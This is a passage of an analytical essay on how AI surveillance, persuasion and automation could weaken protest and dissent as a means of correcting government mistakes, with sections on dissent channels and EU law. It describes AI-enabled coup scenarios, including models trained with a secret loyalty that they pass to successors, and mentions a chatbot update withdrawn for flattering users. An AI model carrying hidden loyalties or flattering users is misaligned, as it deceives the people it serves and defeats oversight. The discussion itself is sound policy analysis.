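| Very low | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Low | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Very high | 30 | 100 | 23% |

If the ministry detains everyone on the second list, it punishes about 10,000 innocent people and gives their families a new grievance. It also teaches everyone else that staying out of politics won't keep them safe. If it uses the shortest list, 70 of the 100 organisers carry on with their plans, and the ministry may believe that the province is quiet.

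Some governments will accept many false alarms. The figures from Xinjiang suggest that officials there were willing to detain thousands of people on weak grounds. Such errors restrain a government only if they harm it too, for instance by using up police time or making people angry enough to protest.

Most people on the list are wrongly flagged because organisers are so rare. Suppose the police run the same program on only 2,000 people whom cameras recorded at an earlier protest, and all 100 organisers are among them. It then flags 90 organisers and only 19 others. This is why AI is better at following people whom the police already suspect than at finding new suspects, a difference that Anastasopoulos and Lian stress. But someone who is organising for the first time may not be among the 2,000.

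It is also easier to forecast where people will protest than who will organise the protests, because protests in a large city are not rare. In 2014 the computer scientist Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that their system, EMBERS, had used news, social media and other public sources to forecast an increase in protests in Brazil in June 2013. People announce many protests in advance, which helps forecasters. Forecasters lose this clue where organisers have to plan in secret, as in the model of Andirin and colleagues, which is where rulers most want it.

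### Which limits better models remove

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they argue that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The result depends on the error rates, which a better program could lower. If a program flagged 99 of the organisers and only 0.01 per cent of everyone else, about half of the 199 people on its list would be organisers.

A second check would also help. If the ministry put the 10,089 people on its original list through another test with the same error rates but different mistakes, about 81 organisers and 100 others would remain. An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need about five years, whereas language models could read the files in a small fraction of that time. The gain in accuracy would be smaller in practice, since a second program that reads the same messages is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

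A program can find organisers only if they differ from other people in some way that shows up in its data. In the village that illustrated Kuran's theory, the man fined over a goat had done nothing before that to set him apart from his neighbours, so even a perfect analysis of his messages could not have identified him.

People also change their behaviour once they learn what the police are looking for. They invent code words, leave their phones at home or make plans in person. Police can retrain their systems often to shorten how long these tricks work, and they can treat missing data as a clue. The Chongqing rule about staying at home for a week comes close to this, but people also stay at home because they are ill or old, so rules like this add to the false alarms.

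In Iran, many people stopped hiding their dissent despite AI surveillance. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-assisted street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. Many women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across the country. The government put down the uprising with live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

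Improving the models helps least when officials manipulate the figures. A local official may hide or inflate alerts, depending on whether his superiors want calm or vigilance. The company that sold the system also has reason to exaggerate its accuracy. A program trained on these records will reproduce their distortions, as well as the gaps left by the self-censorship that Eddie Yang found.

### What a correct prediction is for

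A government that correctly predicts a protest can fix the problem behind it or stop the people who would have complained, and a more detailed prediction can make it less likely to fix the problem. Suppose a ministry learns that villagers below a dam will march next month over the dam's gate schedule. Changing the schedule would cost the ministry 4 units. If it doesn't know who is organising the march, it would have to station police in all eleven villages to prevent it, which would cost 6 units, so it changes the schedule. But if a program identifies the organisers as a schoolteacher and two of her friends, the ministry can detain them at a cost of 1 unit and leave the schedule as it is.

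Research on China by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, suggests that a government with better surveillance can spend less on the public and still reduce the risk of revolt by the same amount. Officials in Henan correctly expected bank customers to protest, but they used that knowledge to obstruct the protest by turning the customers' health codes red, rather than to recover their savings.

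Officials' options also depend on what information the program gives them. The Chongqing system would alert police when a petitioner was angry, out of work or homeless, but it would not assess whether her complaint was justified. A welfare office could use some of the same facts to find her housing. A program could also sort petitions by cause and send the engineers all the complaints about floods at night. The engineers could then see a pattern that settling each complaint locally would hide, without needing to know who had signed the petitions.

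## What would be lost if AI systems made revolt impossible or unwanted?

A program can identify a schoolteacher as an organiser, but a police officer still has to arrest her, and he may refuse. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Protesters can't rely on such refusals. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. A military court jailed him, and other commanders sent in soldiers who killed hundreds of people or more.

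If machines did the work of soldiers and police, nobody would be left to refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have had several reasons to heed their people, and that AI could remove all of them. The last of these reasons is that soldiers and police can refuse.

### Why governments need their people

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments' dependence on people may do more to control them than voting, which is the most visible control. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to educate them and keep them fairly willing to cooperate. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its security forces, so it can't treat their families too badly.

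AI could replace the work that governments depend on people to do. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a month, 90 of them from taxes on people's work. If a third of the workers strike to change the schedule for the dam's gates, the government loses 30 units a month, so it would rather change the schedule and lose 4 units a month in electricity sales. Suppose instead that AI systems do most of the work, and taxes on people's work bring in only 6 units a month. The same strike then costs the government 2 units a month, which is less than it would lose by changing the schedule, so it can wait for the strikers to give up.

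States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they too need little tax from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a precedent. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who had tracked countries over long periods, reported no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic.

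Democracies also look after people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that people lose all influence when they stop working. But an election result takes effect only if officials, judges and soldiers enforce it, and the argument is that AI could replace these people as well.

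Those officials also correct the law as they apply it. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, even when they were worth more, to save the thief's life. They softened the law in this way decades before Parliament changed it. A system that valued the goods correctly would have had more thieves hanged.

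People may also find it harder to challenge a decision made with AI. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend, though a judge still makes the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the program, though it acknowledged that the program is opaque, according to the Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that lawyers can cross-examine an official, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that the reasoning an AI model displays is the reasoning that produced its answer.

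This could happen without anyone planning it. Each replacement of people with AI might bring lower crime, less corruption or a stronger army, and countries that held back would fear falling behind. Measures meant to protect people could weaken them further. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living, and the state would need very little from them. In the final step, a government with AI-run security forces could break up unrest before it put any pressure on leaders, and people would lose the means of reversing the earlier steps.

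The argument depends on several plausible steps, most of which nobody has measured. It assumes that AI systems will become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including policing and war. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as still largely in development. The steps could also happen in a different order. If AI took over office work long before it could replace soldiers, people would lose their economic power but could still revolt.

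### Seizing power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster, deliberate version of this loss. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. With capable enough AI, a small group might need almost no one else's cooperation.

A head of state could replace staff who might object with AI systems that obey him alone. An AI company's leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into military networks or design weapons. Davidson and his co-authors also worried about secret loyalties, where a developer could train a model that seems to serve the army but would favour one person in a crisis. If such models helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

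These scenarios are hypothetical, and a plotter would face obstacles. Several companies compete to build the best models, employees can leak, and a government could use its own AI to look for conspirators. But a government that can detect every conspiracy against it is also safe from justified ones.

### People who no longer want to object

A government that has nothing to fear from its people may still hear their complaints, but it loses the pressure to act on them. If people no longer feel that anything is wrong, it also loses the information in those complaints.

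AI companions could contribute to this without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can offer more patience, affection and entertainment than other people can. A farmer whose field floods every year may feel better after an evening with a sympathetic chatbot, and there is nothing wrong with that. But if he had complained to his neighbours instead, he might have learned that their fields flood on the same nights.

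Someone could also use AI to change people's minds on purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how well AI persuades people. In most of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and prepared in advance.

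The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they were still about 4 points behind it. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

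AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making more inaccurate claims. This matters for error correction because the ministry could use the same method to convince people that rain causes the floods.

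AI changed behaviour as well. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation is therefore unlikely to keep people from dissenting for long. A chatbot that people consult every day could repeat its message, but the experiments did not test that.

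They also did not test whether AI can talk people out of a grievance they know firsthand. The participants were paid volunteers who usually talked for about 15 minutes. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, so it may also be smaller among farmers discussing their own fields.

The effect of AI persuasion depends largely on who can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. It could also give power to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. If the ministry controlled every model in a country, the villagers could not use one to make their case.

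### Advisers that learn from the people they advise

AI might also make people's opinions more alike without anyone trying to persuade them. If villagers all ask the same model why the valley floods, and the model has learned from their writing, they may mistake their own opinions for independent advice.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show how this could mislead a whole population. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of flooding that the gates cause. Each person has their own evidence and also consults an AI that learns from everyone's current opinions. They treat its answer as new evidence, although it already includes what they told it. This makes them more confident, the AI learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

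The outcome depends on

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂,

where *n* is the number of users, *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion, and *λ*₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. Each time an opinion passes from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by this number. If the number is 0.9, an early opinion keeps only about half of 1 per cent of its weight after fifty such trips, and the group gradually finds the truth. If it is 1.1, the early opinion counts about 117 times as much as it did at first. New evidence can't catch up, and the group becomes confident of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

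The proof shows that the group will miss the truth but doesn't show by how much, so the error might be trivial. Real people also talk to each other and check facts. The researchers add that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, and that an AI model can learn from sources other than its users.

Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people who consulted a shared adviser about four controversial subjects. Each time, the group's views clustered near one extreme. This shows how language models behave when told to defer to an authority, but people may be more stubborn.

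Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the range of moral, political and religious ideas in what about 167,000 people wrote to ChatGPT over a year. The range narrowed among people using GPT-4 but widened among people using the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when updated versions arrived, which would fit a feedback loop, but the researchers are not sure of the cause. When they followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't necessarily mean less disagreement, since people can write about fewer subjects and still disagree just as much about each.

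Chatbots could instead make people angrier. Companies often train them to please users, so a chatbot may tell someone with a grievance that he is entirely right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because it flattered users too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI could narrow the range of arguments people hear while hardening the opinions they already hold. Either way, the conversations would be private, so nobody else could answer back, whereas a rival newspaper can challenge a false story in public.

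### Why past tyrannies ended

Even very repressive governments have so far been temporary. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan attributed this more to changes at the top than to revolt from below. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the system. People in both countries, including their leaders, could also see that freer countries were richer.

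Caplan feared that a totalitarian world government would have no such examples to learn from and no foreign armies to defeat it. New technology might solve the problem of succession, for instance by greatly extending a leader's life. He guessed that such a government had a 5 per cent chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more.

In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI able to do all the work people do could make a regime last far longer. Its founders could store a detailed statement of their values in many digital copies, so that damage to one would not matter. AI systems would interpret and enforce those values. These systems would not age, and their operators could compare them with stored copies of the original systems and reset any that drifted. They thought such an institution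 could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military power supported it.

Removing succession could make a regime last far longer. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 25 years, and each new leader has a one in four chance of abandoning its methods. The regime then has about a 32 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI removed successions and left only a 1 in 10,000 chance of change each year, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

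Finnveden and his co-authors describe something that could happen, but only under demanding conditions. The AI systems would have to reliably do what their founders intended, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, and the institution would have to be strong enough that no rival could overthrow it. Succession is also a less dependable route to freedom than Caplan's examples suggest, since North Korea has had two new leaders without becoming much freer. People could also use the same methods to protect a democratic constitution, including the right to change it.

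### Which mistakes would last longest

A government run largely by AI might correct mistakes of fact faster than governments do now. A program could compare the dam's logbook with the dates of the floods in seconds, without a teacher having to collect them. Mistakes of execution might also become rarer, since a staff shortage would not stop the system from sounding the siren.

The planners' belief that tenant farmers deserve no compensation would probably last longest. An AI system could record every lost crop accurately and still treat the losses as acceptable because it was instructed to. One built in 1750 to preserve the values of Britain's governing class would have administered slavery efficiently. It could also have stopped the slave revolts and answered the abolitionists' petitions with better propaganda.

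Some factual mistakes would also last, if the system's values depended on them. Slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were content. A government that justified its policy by making the same claim about the tenants would have little reason to let its AI find out otherwise.

The founders could tell the system to change its values if it heard a good moral argument. But they would also decide who could argue with it and which arguments counted as good. If they thought tenants had no claim worth hearing, they might not let them speak to it.

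### The case for prevention

Preventing every revolt might still be justified if the alternative were worse. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

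If one person in ten million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, a world of eight billion people would have 800 would-be attackers. Even if police stopped 99 per cent of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. Punishing the attackers afterwards would be useless, so Bostrom thought such a world would need preventive policing that stopped almost all of them. He sketched a system in which everyone wore a device with cameras and microphones, but warned that a despotic government could abuse such surveillance.

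Nobody knows whether such a technology exists, but if it does, this argument is strong, because a civilisation that has destroyed itself can't correct any more mistakes. Even then, the police would need to stop people from building bombs, not from marching about a dam. They might do this by controlling a few materials or machines instead of watching everyone. If they did watch everyone, they would find the schoolteacher as well as the bomb-maker, and the government could decide for itself what to do about her.

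A more hopeful argument is that AI could find mistakes better than protest does. This would not take courage, and it could include the views of people who can't spare a day to march. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report a study in which a language model wrote statements of a group's shared views, and participants preferred them to those written by human mediators. In 2024 Taiwan asked 447 randomly chosen citizens to discuss online the problem of fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, parliament passed a law, and such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

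In both cases, people were free to say what they thought, and AI helped them make themselves heard. Taiwan's politicians also had to stand for election. So these examples give little support to the idea that AI could replace dissent in a country where people can't object.

### An AI that refuses

Another proposal is to have AI systems refuse unjust orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company tries to train into the model. Anthropic writes that past seizures of power needed the help of many soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that replacing them with AI could remove this check. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. When judging legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power fairly or by fraud and force, whether anyone can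 still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

But whoever trains a model decides what it will refuse. A government that wanted an obedient army could train its own model or alter a publicly released one. Anthropic also says it has some specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model that refused in tests would also refuse in a real coup, especially if its developer had given it a secret loyalty.

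Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse. If 1,000 drones run copies of a model that has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, nine times out of ten none will refuse. The outcome would depend on how one company trained the model instead of on many people's consciences. Good training might make the model far more likely to refuse than any soldier, in which case all 1,000 drones would stay on the ground.

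An elected government could fairly object to that. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a government that buys a model may also get the developer's values, which nobody voted for. They suggest letting representative groups of citizens help write the rules a model is trained on, and cite experiments in which models trained this way were about as safe as ordinary ones and less biased.

Even a model trained with good intentions could refuse to help a justified revolt, since people who overthrow a government usually break its laws. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what laws are meant to protect as well as their wording, but doing so may not settle a real case. A model asked to help the activists who chose Nepal's interim prime minister on Discord would have had to judge whether they were replacing a failed government or bypassing a constitution, and many Nepalis would have disagreed about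 the answer.

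## Which institutions keep the warning and reduce the harm?

A revolt can show a government its mistake and force it to respond, but people may die before it does either. Democracies have courts, ombudsmen, opposition parties and protected channels for civil servants partly to do both with less harm. One way to judge these institutions is by whether they give rulers a reason to act or only give people somewhere to file complaints.

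### Citizens as editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) argued that democracies have to guard against two mistakes, since a government may overlook a policy that would serve the public or adopt one that serves only a faction. Elections reduce oversights because parties compete to propose policies. They do less to stop factions, since a majority can vote for its own interests and insiders can hide what they do. Pettit therefore thinks people must also be able to challenge particular decisions before an impartial body, with some chance of winning.

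He compares voters to a newspaper's writers and challengers to its editors. An editor has power over an article even if she changes nothing, because she could have stopped it. Writers may also cut a doubtful paragraph before she sees it. Similarly, a minister may drop a plan because he expects to lose in court. A court that hears few cases may therefore be working well, or people may have given up on it.

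People can challenge a decision by argument only if somebody can give the reasons for it. Pettit uses a voting puzzle to show why referendums make this difficult. Suppose three people vote on the dam.

| | Do the gates cause the floods? | If so, should the schedule change? | Should the schedule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
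| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each person's answers are consistent. A villager who asks why the schedule stays the same can't get a sensible answer, because nobody holds the majority's combination of views. Pettit concludes that people should govern mainly through representatives, who can notice a contradiction and have to defend their decisions.

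He adds that contestation depends on openness about what the government is doing, trust that judges will be fair, and reasons that everyone accepts as relevant. The last condition makes mistakes of value hard to correct. If nearly everyone thinks tenants have no claim to compensation, a tribunal that hears them fairly may still dismiss their case.

### What each body could do about the dam

A post on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, explains Pettit's distinction between influence and control with the example of a man waving his arms in a road. Drivers swerve to avoid him, but follow his directions only if they recognise his authority. Similarly, some bodies in the table have only influence, while others also have control.

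| Body | What it could do | Steps it mainly helps with | Does it give the minister a reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about the state) | Compare the logbook with complaints from all eleven villages | Noticing the error and reporting it | Not much, if it can only make recommendations |
| Court | Make the ministry produce the logbook and obey the law | Getting the facts to those in power, giving them a reason to act, changing course | Yes, if the ministry has broken a law and obeys judges |
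| Opposition party | Question the minister and offer voters a replacement | Reporting the error, giving a reason to act, replacing the minister | Yes, if he could lose votes over it |
| Public assembly | Show how many people object, and disrupt business | Reporting the error, giving a reason to act | Yes, if he cannot ignore the crowd |

A scandal in the Netherlands shows how these bodies can make up for each other's failures. The tax office ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often because of small paperwork errors. In 2017 the national ombudsman investigated one group of cases and recommended compensation, but the tax office did not pay it. The highest administrative court upheld the office's harsh reading of the law until 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, and a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers,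 officials, judges and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the next month.

The ombudsman had the information more than three years before the cabinet fell, but ministers had little reason to act until parliament and the press made the scandal dangerous for them. Even after the cabinet fell, the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later.

Adding more bodies doesn't always help, because people can also use them to block a correction. Suppose each of five bodies independently stops 30 per cent of bad decisions and 10 per cent of good ones. Together they let through only 17 per cent of the bad decisions, but also only 59 per cent of the good ones. If the ministry adopts a safer gate schedule, the factory owners have five chances to stop it, and they can afford better lawyers than the villagers.

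Pettit (2004) also argued in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that politicians are unreliable judges when their own re-election is at stake. The minister neglects the villages partly because his party is sure to win there, so an independent dam regulator might treat them better. Critics reply that voters can't remove a regulator, and that such bodies need democratic control of their own.

### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

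A government can also look for mistakes in a policy before announcing it. Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan whatever he thinks of it. This is safer for him than real dissent, but it may not work as well.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. They asked people to decide how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant believed she was exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written all the arguments she received. In some groups, one person argued for a much higher award than the others wanted. Participants learned either that he believed this or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

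Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent led to better results than a devil's advocate did, whether or not people knew the advocate's real opinion. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

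In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether real disagreement helps a group use facts that its members hold separately. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most students therefore preferred the wrong candidate at first, and a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

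| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred a wrong candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Dissent helped even when the dissenter was wrong, much as Mill thought it would. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups whose members agreed, and mentioned more of the facts about the candidates. One group whose members agreed chose without mentioning any of them.

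The difference between 7 and 26 per cent is only just statistically significant, and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random. The students also all wanted the right answer and could not punish each other for disagreeing, which is rarely true of a cabinet. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues do cite reviews in which appointed critics, or devil's advocates, improved group decisions. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a government should appoint a critic if it has none, but would do better to protect the officials who already disagree.

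### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department has tried to protect officials who dissent for more than fifty years. In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. When it leaked, President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The department kept them on, and the next year it gave its staff a formal right to dissent. This became the Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can write confidentially to the department's leaders. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* forbids reprisals against those who use it, and the department's policy planning staff must respond to each message.

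In April 1971 the American consul in Dhaka, Archer Blood, let his staff send a telegram protesting that the United States was doing nothing to stop the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Many people call it the first Dissent Channel message. Nixon did not change his policy, and Blood lost his post.

Diplomats have sent few dissent messages since. Berndt and Holzer count 404 in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports 75 messages in Jimmy Carter's four years as president and 84 in the twelve years of Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Carter's officials had a reputation for welcoming dissent, although one prolific writer sent some of the messages in those years. In 2008, during the Iraq war, the department received one message.

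People who know the channel well disagree about whether it works. Berndt, a department historian, and Holzer, a diplomat who used to oversee the channel, say that messages have prompted policy reviews and changed how leaders thought about a problem years later. But most of the recent files are secret, so outsiders can't check this. A critic in The Foreign Service Journal concluded that the channel had had little effect on foreign policy, and that its real success was keeping dissent quiet in a way the public could support.

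Diplomats in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel on 13 July 2021 to warn that security in Afghanistan was deteriorating, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Afghan government fell a month later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had taken the message into account. The day after the diplomats sent it, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States, but that was too soon for the warning to have been the main cause.

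Blinken at first refused to give the dissent cable to Congress, and a committee chairman announced a subpoena, as Local 10's *House GOP to subpoena Blinken over Afghanistan dissent cable* (2023) reports. Blinken eventually let two members of the committee read it. He had a reason to refuse, since diplomats may write less frankly if they expect politicians to read their messages. But secrecy also lets a secretary of state ignore a warning without anyone outside the department finding out, so the channel informs leaders but loses most of the pressure that dissent can put on them to act.

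In 2025 diplomats and aid workers used the channel to oppose the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits them with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the government still closed the agency. One signer said the secretary of state had publicly denied that their message existed.

The department's rules still mentioned the channel in January 2026, but a channel is of little use if people are afraid to report bad news in the ordinary way. AFSA, the American diplomats' union, surveyed its members for *Trust is Gone* (2026) and received 1,061 responses. Some said that reports from abroad had to fit Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union is in dispute with the government, and unhappy members may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that this happens than of how often it does.

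### Two open letters in 2025

In June 2025, staff at two other American agencies publicly criticised their leaders. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, they signed the Bethesda Declaration to protest against the cancellation of research grants, among other things. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), nearly 300 people signed a "Declaration of Dissent", according to Government Executive (2025). The signatories accused the administration of undermining the agency's mission and creating a culture of fear.

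On 3 July the EPA put about 140 of the signers on leave. It said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for officials who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda (MS NOW, *EPA scrambles to punish staffers who signed onto anti-Trump ‘dissent’ statement*). According to Senator Murray's office (2026), the agency later fired 20 of them and suspended the rest, but Government Executive reported that some received only a reprimand.

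The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the signers at his agency had misunderstood some of its policies but that respectful dissent in science was productive. He had himself been a prominent dissenter against COVID lockdowns. Most of the NIH signers faced no punishment, according to a comparison of agencies in YubaNet (2026). The comparison comes from a group helping to represent some of the fired EPA staff.

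An elected government can fairly expect unelected officials to carry out policies they dislike, but criticising a policy is different from refusing to carry it out. The senators wrote that the EPA had produced no evidence that the signers had used official resources or acted in their professional capacity.

Neither letter seems to have changed much. The EPA signers had objected to dismantling the agency's research office, and less than three weeks later the agency announced it was closing the office. At the NIH, a lawsuit achieved more than the letter. A federal judge ruled in June that many of the grant cancellations were illegal and ordered the agency to restore the money, but in August the Supreme Court suspended that part of his ruling.

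Seven of the fired EPA staff also sued in July 2026 to get their jobs back (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). Their union sued in September, claiming that the agency had ended its contract partly to make it easier to punish the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). Even if these lawsuits succeed, other officials will have seen that signing a letter can mean more than a year without a job.

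### European limits on prediction by machine

Rules can also stop a government from using AI to silence people before they object. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of their personality. Police could not use a program to rate the schoolteacher as a likely criminal because she is unemployed and quarrels with her family. They may still use AI to help a person assess evidence that already links a suspect to a crime, such as records showing that the suspect bought explosives.

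The ban has gaps that matter for dissent. It covers predictions of crime, so it might not cover a program that only predicts who will organise a peaceful march, which is not a crime. European data protection law partly closes this gap by restricting the use of information about people's political opinions. The ban also allows systems that combine profiling with other evidence, and it generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as which square a crowd will fill. Other parts of the Act limit facial recognition in public but allow cameras that detect unusual crowds without identifying anyone, like those France has tested.

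The Act's largest gap is its exemption for systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The intelligence services most likely to watch protest organisers can therefore use tools that the Act bans ordinary police from using. They still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, but a court cannot stop a violation until someone discovers it.

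A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. The Act may therefore give the firms that sell these systems a stronger reason to comply than it gives the police who use them.

European law also lets people contest some automated decisions about them. If a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, is made entirely by computer, the person can usually ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Separate and weaker rules apply to the police. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, people will be able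 to ask for an explanation of many decisions based on those systems.

These rights help people who know that a machine has scored them. If officials refuse the teacher a permit because of her score, she can challenge the decision. But she may never learn that she had a score if they quietly read her messages and warn her friends to stay away.

Organisations can sometimes sue without waiting for a victim to come forward. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine official records and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union challenged it, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.
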